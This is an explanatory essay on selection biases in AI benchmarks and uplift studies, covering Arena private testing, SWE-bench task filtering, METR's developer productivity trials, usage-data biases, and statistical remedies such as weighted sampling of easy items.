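Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. As Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a plain share of wins would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a strength π for each model from all the votes together. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

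π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

Arena converts these strengths into scores on the same scale as chess ratings. Ignoring ties, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

A task leaderboard, such as the official one for SWE-bench Verified, ranks entries by how many of a fixed set of tasks they solve. Teams decide what to submit, and the same software grades every entry. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the agent software that gives the model tools and directs its work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that entries using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different scaffolds solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. Teams chose their own scaffolds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, but it does show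 that an entry's rank depends on more than the model.

### The best of several tries

Suppose a developer tests *N* versions of a model that are all equally able, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The largest error is below *x* only if all *N* errors are, which has probability Φ(*x*/*s*)ᴺ, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Averaging over this distribution gives

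expected best score = true ability + *c* × *s*,

where *c* = ∫ *z* *N* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*z* and φ is the standard normal density. The value of *c* depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | *c* | Gain if *s* = 5 points | Gain if *s* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

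A realistic *s* for Arena is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Their error margins were about ±20 points, which implies an *s* of about 10 if these are 95% intervals.

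Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice and got much larger gains. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while their detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, both far more than voting noise produces.

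Real differences between versions could account for some of that spread. If the versions' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 30 points and *s* is 10, the best of ten scores averages 49 points above the family's mean. About 44 of those points come from real ability and 5 from luck, whereas luck adds about 15 points when all ten versions are equal. Singh and colleagues found a 38-point gap between two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059.

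A developer who finds and releases a better version has made a real improvement, at least in what Arena's voters prefer. But if a competitor tests only one version, the ranking compares the best of one family with a typical member of another. The ranking can also mislead if the public gets a different model from the one voters saw. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the operators' statement that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added Meta's publicly released version to Arena.

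On a fixed benchmark, the gain from luck is usually smaller, because versions of one model answer the same questions and make similar mistakes. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how far ahead a model must be to rule out luck when its developer has tested 27 related versions. The required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how similar the related ones are.

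### What the audit of Arena found

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. To find private tests, they sampled votes from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 10 private models to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta or Google gained.

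They also found large differences in exposure. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's votes, while the maximum for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. More votes make a model's score more precise without raising it on average, but they also give the developer more user prompts, which it could use for training.

Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and opponents. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation with four models that retiring one while the mix of prompts was shifting could change how the others ranked.

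To test whether Arena data helps in training, researchers trained three versions of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training set. They then had GPT-4o judge each version against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
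| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training clearly improved performance on prompts like Arena's, but not MMLU scores. Users also reuse prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on prompts similar to the test's.

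### The operators' reply and the rules in 2026

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the variance in *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s simulation was chosen arbitrarily. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table above with an *s* of 5, and calls the simulation's 50 to 100 points a significant overstatement. It also points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because publishing only the higher of two such scores still produces a biased result.

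LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said anyone could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

The operators' best argument is that new votes dilute the bias. This means the error is largest at launch. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, 3,000 more votes cast after the release cut the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 more cut it to about 1.

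By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) stated that all developers could test multiple versions before release. Arena's newer rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow this within the system's capacity. Arena shares the results privately and then removes the anonymous models. If the developer later releases a tested model, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, but doesn't say how many. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but not a public one. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

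These rules make some of the selection visible but don't end it. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number tested at once, for example at three, but the current rules require neither.

### Prompts and voters that follow the models

Arena's users choose what to ask, and their choices depend partly on which models are available. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If coding makes up 20% of prompts, A wins 48% of votes overall and ranks below B. If a popular new coding model attracts more programmers and coding rises to 50% of prompts, A wins 52.5% and moves ahead, although neither A nor B has changed.

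Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in September 2025 an image generator nicknamed nano-banana attracted so many users that requests to create images appeared in a test of models that could read images but not create them. Arena filtered those requests out. In 2026 it also began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. These comparisons had longer and harder prompts, and voters favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its statistical model to correct for this preference.

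Arena's ranking of AI agents had a more direct form of post-treatment selection. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. If one agent made mistakes in 10 of 100 sessions and fixed 5, while another made mistakes in 40 and fixed 28, the first would score 50% and the second 70%, even though the second left 12 mistakes unfixed and the first only 5. Arena recognised that agents got no credit for getting things right the first time, and now counts every turn it can judge.

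### Choosing tasks because they separate the leaders

When the best models have similar scores, evaluators may be tempted to score them only on the tasks where they differ. Liu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguished any of them.

The first analysis compared each neighbouring pair in the top thirty with an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the tasks that one entry solved and the other failed, and calculates how often fair coin flips would divide them at least as unevenly. Neighbours typically disagreed on 61 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task. With 61 disagreements, one entry would need a lead of about 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, to reach the usual threshold for significance, and none of the 29 pairs came close.

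Liu and colleagues then rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three pairs of neighbouring entries swapped places. The tests still did not separate any of the pairs, because removing tasks on which two entries agree adds no information about which is better.

The selection causes the swaps. The rescoring takes the same 250 successes from each of the top twenty, so their order relative to each other can't change, and every swap must involve an entry ranked 21st to 30th. An entry in that range gains ground when the rescoring drops a task that it failed and all of the top twenty solved. Li classes this kind of rescoring as circular analysis.

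More tasks would help, but Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks like the current ones. They suggest adding tasks on which leading entries disagree and one does consistently better. This is reasonable if builders choose a type of task and then test the models on new examples. If builders instead accept individual tasks according to which leader solved them, they can make one of two equally good models appear better.

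Selecting on the prompt itself avoids that problem. Arena's Expert ranking uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised reasoning, a criterion that doesn't depend on which model wins. Arena reports that this separates models more sharply. But if the Expert ranking has only 5.5% of the votes, its error margins are about four times as wide as the full ranking's, so the gaps between models must also be about four times as large to be equally convincing.

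### Which gaps mean something

Even without private testing, the leader of a large public ranking is the best of many noisy results, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this excess by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. For the two leaders of SWE-bench Verified, tied at 79.2%, the estimate was about 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and halving it would take about four times as many tasks.

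The 0.9-point correction matters only for claims about a wider class of tasks. The leaders solved 396 of these 500 tasks, but they would probably do slightly worse on another 500 of the same kind. Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking models on half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

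Small leads on other leaderboards are just as doubtful. Yang and Chen examined 394 neighbouring pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 of the differences lacked statistical support, even before they considered private testing. Larger gaps are more often statistically significant. Of all 435 pairs in SWE-bench Verified's top thirty, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. On a larger SWE-bench set, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. In a separate coding test of ten models, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports clear differences within three of nine neighbouring pairs.

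Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold within all the models' error margins. If two models' spreads overlap, Arena treats them as tied. A tie means that the votes don't establish which model is better, so the models may still differ in quality.

Neither kind of leaderboard measures absolute ability. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the ratios between strengths, so multiplying every strength by ten would not change the predicted votes. An Arena score therefore describes how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models, even if all the answers are wrong. A SWE-bench percentage depends on the scaffold and includes the faulty tasks described earlier, though it seems more absolute than an Arena score.

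## What goes wrong when people choose tasks, or drop out, because of AI?

If people withhold the tasks that AI helps with most from an uplift trial, the trial understates how much time AI saves across all their work. Records of ordinary AI use tend to overstate the savings, because people mostly use AI for tasks they expect it to handle. METR ran into the first problem when it repeated an experiment with software developers. Enough of them disliked working without AI that METR called its result unreliable.

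### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first trial. They recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years. The trial had three steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
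2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work and reported how long it took.

Developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues then fitted the equation

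log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The effect of allowing AI is a proportional change in time of *e*ᵝ − 1.

Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times gives a 34% increase, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to have slightly longer forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't introduce post-treatment bias, since developers made them before the coin flip. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

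After the trial, one developer said they probably wouldn't join another, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Ten had taken part before. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported these results:

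| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. The +19% figure also covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% figure covers only the ten who agreed to come back.

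METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some didn't finish tasks they had submitted when AI was forbidden. Developers who ran agents also found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while the agent was busy.

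### Tasks that never enter the trial

Developers withhold tasks before the coin flip, which still divides the submitted tasks at random, so the comparison remains fair. The estimate is right for those tasks and those developers, but wrong for their work as a whole.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, and the developer withholds those 30.

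| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 70 | 700 | 630 | 10% |
| Withheld | 30 | 300 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 750 | 25% |

The trial finds a saving of 10%, when AI would save 25% across all the work. In general,

shortfall = share of work withheld × (saving on withheld work − saving on submitted work),

which here is 0.3 × 50, or 15 percentage points. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would not reduce it.

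Calculating total time saved requires measuring the share of work in hours. If the 30 withheld tasks would take 30 hours each instead of 10, they make up 56% of the work, and the true saving rises to 38%. This matters because developers have the most reason to withhold long tasks. One told METR they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of tasks that are missing. If 40% of developers each withheld 30% of their work, only 12% of the work would be missing. If AI saved 60% of the time on that work and 4% on the rest, the true saving would be about 11%. Including developers who refused to take part could raise it further.

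*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for signs of this selection in METR's published data. AI cut task time by about 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The most-helped developer saved an estimated 25%. The paper then assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings would have been near the top of the observed range, which gives an overall saving of about 20%.

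TFD deliberately uses values on the high side, including the one-hour cut-off, and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The true figure could still be above 20%, because the withheld tasks could have larger savings than any that developers submitted.

METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound. That follows if developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, but they may not know which tasks those are. In early 2025, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. TFD's comparison suggests that their later forecasts were of some use, though it has no stated margin of error. The pay cut may also have put off developers for reasons unrelated to AI.

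### Tasks that developers leave unfinished

Leaving a task unfinished is different because it happens after the coin flip and can depend on how the coin lands. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their AI-forbidden tasks. If developers give up on the hardest AI-forbidden tasks, the ones they finish are easier than the AI-allowed tasks, as in the invented trial where AI appeared to triple the time a task takes. The estimate can then be wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted.

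The developer who finished no AI-forbidden tasks has no unaided times, so the trial can compare this person's AI-allowed times only with other people's unaided times. If the developer is slower than average, working with AI will look slower.

Becker and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking developers to commit to every task. Developers still failed to complete seven AI-forbidden tasks (about 6% of that group) and six AI-allowed ones (about 4%), too few to explain the slowdown. For the 19% slowdown to disappear, the seven unfinished AI-forbidden tasks would each have had to take roughly 18 times as long as finished ones with similar forecasts.

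Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. These could have affected the result more. If all 24 had been AI-forbidden, they and the other seven would have needed to take only about 2.2 times as long as similar finished tasks to erase the slowdown. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks, asked developers about them, and found no sign that developers dropped them because AI was forbidden.

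They also repeated the analysis using only developers who had completed all their tasks, and found a 21% slowdown. This is mildly reassuring, but it selects developers by whether they finished, which access to AI could have influenced. When they excluded only the developers with unfinished AI-forbidden tasks, the slowdown rose to 42%, which shows how much the result can depend on a few people.

### Work that would not exist without AI

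AI can also change what people choose to do. Some developers in the follow-up told METR that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents, to make use of what AI does well.

Suppose a researcher without AI would spend an hour making a simple chart. With AI, the researcher spends that hour making an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI hasn't saved the researcher nine hours, because without it they wouldn't have built the dashboard. They gained the extra value of the dashboard over the chart, which may be small.

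For this reason, METR asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (*METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier*, 2026). Both figures are self-reports, and the developers in the early-2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

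The same problem affects time savings calculated from finished work. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its own staff using Claude Code and estimated that AI had cut the time for those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It called this a soft upper bound on the true benefit. Epoch AI gives a similar warning in an analysis of engineers using OpenAI's Codex, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

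A trial that fixes the list of tasks before random assignment won't count the dashboard as a nine-hour saving. But it also misses the benefit of any work that becomes worthwhile only with AI, and it can't completely control how much work people do within a task. Developers in the early-2025 trial wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. They may have done more work or written wordier code, or the difference could be chance (p = 0.16).

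### The opposite bias in usage data

Suppose the developer with 100 tasks uses AI only on the 30 withheld from the trial. A record of that use would show a saving of 60% and the trial would show 10%, but using AI on all 100 tasks would still save 25%. The developer's choice of tasks therefore makes the first estimate too high and the second too low.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million requests to Anthropic's API, mostly from businesses. All came from one week in November 2025, and most used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report also used Sonnet 4.5 to judge from each transcript whether Claude had succeeded and to estimate how long the task would take a person alone.

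In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to these data estimates how long a task takes a human when the model's success rate is 50%, which can be compared with METR's time horizon for the same model.

| Data | Who chose the tasks | Human time at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | METR | 2 hours |
| API requests | Businesses | 3.5 hours |
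| Claude.ai conversations | People using the chat service | About 19 hours |

Appel and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that METR gives models a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose what to bring to Claude. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate will overstate how well Claude does on tasks in general. Suppose Claude could do 30 of 100 five-hour tasks. Users who can partly tell which ones might bring it 24 of those 30 and only 16 of the other 70. Claude would then succeed on 24 of 40 tasks, or 60%, although it can do only 30% of the full set.

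People may also drop a conversation that is going badly. If someone gives up on a ten-hour project because Claude fails at the first hour's work, the transcript may look like a failed one-hour task. The failure would then lower the success rate for short tasks but not for long ones.

Selection doesn't account for the whole difference between 2 and 19 hours. People on Claude.ai can correct mistakes and break a task into steps, while METR's models work alone. The 19-hour figure also comes from extending a straight line beyond the data, and each point on the graph is an average for a type of work, not a single task. Appel and colleagues mainly checked whether their automated ratings were directionally accurate. Each API record contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it can be hard to tell what the whole task was.

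Users' choices can hide progress too. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not raise the success rate, because people may respond by bringing it harder tasks. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months, so the mix of work seems to shift.

The mix of people using AI also changes as some drop out. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same type of task with the same model. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people with poor results may also have stopped using it. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful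 group quits, the average among those who remain rises to about 73% without anyone improving.

### Redesigning the trial

METR has proposed several changes to its trials, each of which deals with some of these problems better than others.

| Redesign | Withheld tasks | Developers who won't join | Unfinished tasks | Changes in what people work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone fixed tasks | Prevents them | Little effect | Little effect | Can't measure them |
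| Run shorter trials, with higher pay | Reduces them | Reduces them | Reduces them | Can't measure them |
| Randomise whole developers | Reduces them | Makes this worse | Developers may quit instead | Could measure them |

Researchers can also choose badly when they assign fixed tasks instead of letting developers choose. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, every programmer built the same simple web server. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is nothing like this, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Fixed tasks may also take developers away from the projects they know, and familiarity with the project was one of the likely reasons for the slowdown in early 2025.

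Shorter trials with higher pay seem the most direct response to developers' reluctance to work without AI, since developers would give it up for less time and be paid more. But shorter trials leave out long tasks, where AI may save the most time. METR had already asked for tasks of no more than two hours in its first trial, and developers said these were smaller than their usual work.

If researchers randomise developers instead of tasks, each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Researchers could then see whether people with AI take on different work, provided they have a good measure of its value. The amount of code and the number of completed changes are not good measures, because AI can increase both without anyone getting more done. METR expects this design to put off even more developers and to need a larger sample.

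The size of that second problem depends on how much developers differ. The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer. If task times from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, then 800 tasks carry about as much information as 800 / (1 + 13 × 0.3), or 163, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the figure is 485. Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little once they had accounted for the forecasts, which suggests a fairly low correlation. But developers may also differ in how much AI helps them, which would make the estimate less precise.

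Recent guidance on AI trials deals best with problems that arise after random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people or tasks by their assigned group even if someone didn't follow the assignment. In the early-2025 trial, developers used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that researchers checked, and used it in 3 of 54 AI-forbidden ones. Removing those tasks would have selected on the developers' own behaviour.

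An intention-to-treat analysis can't supply a time for a task that nobody finished, so the main outcome would have to be something every assigned task has, such as whether the developer finished it within a set number of hours. The guidelines also recommend recording skills and experience before randomising, tracking who drops out of each group, and asking them why. If people without AI dropped out when they struggled, the strongest would remain in that group, making the benefit of AI look smaller. The guidelines give this as an example but wrongly conclude that it exaggerates the benefit.

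None of this recovers a task that a developer never submitted. For such tasks, the guidelines can only recommend that researchers define their target population and report how well the sample matches it. METR could go a little further by asking developers to list the tasks they withhold, with forecasts, so it would at least know how much work is missing.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. One suggested using companies' existing phased launches, in which some staff get a new AI tool before others. If the order depends on something unrelated to the staff, such as office location, researchers can compare the two groups without asking anyone to give up a tool they already have. But the staff who are still waiting will often have older AI tools, so the comparison would show what the new tool adds,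 not how staff would do without AI.

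## Which designs prevent or correct these biases?

One of the most useful designs keeps the items that models fail and adds a random sample of the items they pass. The hard items still separate strong models, and the random sample lets evaluators estimate how each model would score on the whole pool. No single design removes all of these biases. Faulty items and difficulty ratings that AI has influenced need other remedies.

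### Setting the target and the rule first

Benchmark builders can write down the target population, the item pool and the rule for choosing items before they test any model whose score they will publish. Otherwise they could try ten rules and keep the one with the most striking result, which would exaggerate that result in the same way that testing ten versions of a model and publishing only the best score does.

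The released items also have to follow the published rule. Li checked ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommending products and predicting missing facts. For the seven whose original pool was available, the release left out between 20% and 99.97% of the pool. Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. For WN18, a benchmark built from a database of word meanings, applying the published rule gives a set that differs greatly from the released one. Only 15% of the entries in either set appear in both.

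Choosing a filtering rule in advance doesn't make it unbiased. For example, a rule that keeps only the items five particular models fail is just as biased if the builders announce it beforehand.

### Rating difficulty without AI's influence

If AI has shortened the times people take, builders can look for difficulty ratings that it could not have changed.

Old records are the least expensive source of human completion times. AI assistants can't have affected a contest time from 2019, and the recorded time won't change. But competitors often publish their solutions, so a current model may have been trained on them. The tasks may also no longer resemble the work a capability claim is about.

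Evaluators can instead pay people to work without AI under supervision, which matters because people don't always follow the rules, as the early-2025 developer trial showed. Evaluators still have to account for people who give up, for example with the survival estimates described earlier. These baselines can also become outdated. Someone who has worked with AI for years may be slower without it, so an unaided time recorded in 2030 might not match one from 2022 for the same task.

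The third option is to calculate difficulty from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this for puzzles that ask a model to continue a sequence. One begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of a puzzle is the smallest value, over all rules that give the right continuation, of

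cost of the rule in bits + log₂(steps needed to apply it).

Both numbers come from a fixed language model, called the reference model. The first is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the rule's wording after seeing the sequence. The second is the number of steps, counted as the tokens, or pieces of text, it processes in applying the rule. If the wording has a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and applying it takes 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + log₂ 1,024 = 50 bits. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer by trying rules from most to least probable.

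This method can rate a puzzle before any person or leading model has solved it. It also screens out ambiguous puzzles. For example, Hernández-Orallo rejects "a, b, b, c, c" because the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. Across twelve models, puzzles with higher ratings had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

The ratings are only upper bounds, because someone might find an easier rule. They also depend on the reference model. The tested models can't change the ratings, but a model trained on newer facts may find some puzzles much easier than their ratings indicate. Nobody has a comparable formula for most practical work, such as repairing software.

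### Separating the voters from the scored models

The simplest way to prevent the own-vote penalty is to filter with models that will never appear in the ranking.

If builders want to rank every model, they can split the models into two groups and let each group choose the items for the other. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with thousands of models on five existing benchmarks:

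1. They divided the owners, meaning the people and organisations that had published the models, into two halves.
2. Using one half's answers, they looked for items that didn't favour any model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, balanced by topic and difficulty.
3. They scored the other half's models on those items, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

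The new rankings closely matched the originals. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, but the share was much higher among pairs within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on the chosen items | Reversed on matched random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
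| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Each model was scored on items chosen without using its own answers or those of any other model from the same owner, so own votes can't explain the reversals. The order of many pairs of models with close scores still depended on which items were chosen. Zheng and Yang don't claim that their chosen items make a better test, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

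Li points out that splitting by owner leaves another gap. Two owners can each adapt the same Llama model, so a model's close relatives may still influence which items it answers. Splitting by model line would reduce this problem. With either split, models in the two halves answer different items, so builders can't directly compare models from different halves.

A larger panel reduces the own-vote penalty, as Li's measurements showed, but not the part that comes from other models in the same line. Spreading the seats across model lines reduces that part, but in most of Li's tests it lowered the scores of the lines that gained seats by 0.05 to 0.26 points. Li didn't test whether the resulting rankings were more accurate.

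Builders can also rerun the panel and publish only the new scores. This removes the circular analysis but not the effect of a model's particular weaknesses, so a panel model can still score lower than an equally able model outside the panel.

### Keeping a random share of the easy items

The remedies so far make the comparison between models fairer, but the kept items are still harder than the full pool. To estimate a model's score on the full pool, builders also need some of the items the filter would normally remove.

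Suppose a panel fails 200 of 1,000 items and passes the other 800. The builders keep all 200 failed items and a random 80 of the passed ones. A new model then solves 50 of the 200 and 76 of the 80.

| Panel's result | Items in pool | Items kept | Weight | Solved by new model | Estimated solved in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 200 | 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Passed | 800 | 80 | 10 | 76 | 760 |
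| **Total** | **1,000** | **280** | | **126** | **810** |

On the 200 hard items alone, the model scores 25%. Its plain score on all 280 is 45%, which describes neither the hard items nor the pool. The weighted estimate for the pool is 81%. Each easy item had a 1 in 10 chance of staying, so it stands for ten items. In general,

estimated pool score = (1/*N*) × sum of (result ÷ probability of keeping the item),

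where *N* is the number of items in the pool, the sum runs over the kept items, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Weighting also cancels the own-vote penalty on average, even if builders score the same answers they used to choose the items. In the first example, A and B each solve 60% of 1,000 items, and the builder keeps the 400 that A failed. Suppose the builder adds a random 60 of the 600 that A solved and gives each a weight of 10. A solves none of the 400 and all of the 60, so its weighted total is 0 + 60 × 10 = 600, or 60%. B solves 240 of the 400 and about 36 of the 60, so its total is about 240 + 36 × 10 = 600, also 60%.

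The 81% has a margin of error of just under 4 points because 80 easy items represent 800. With 160 easy items, the margin would be about 2.4 points. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proves that this kind of estimate is right on average as long as builders draw at least one item at random from each group. The proof holds even with a single easy item, but the estimate would then be useless in practice, because it would be 85% if the model solved that item and 5% if it didn't.

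Weighting can't help if the easy items had no chance of staying. Their weight would be one divided by zero, and giving the hard items more weight adds no information about the easy ones. The model solved 50 of the 200 hard items and could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 800 easy items, so its pool score could be anything from 5% to 85%.

Testing more items doesn't correct bias in how the items were selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used conversations in which people had rated every model response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then averaged the ratings as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

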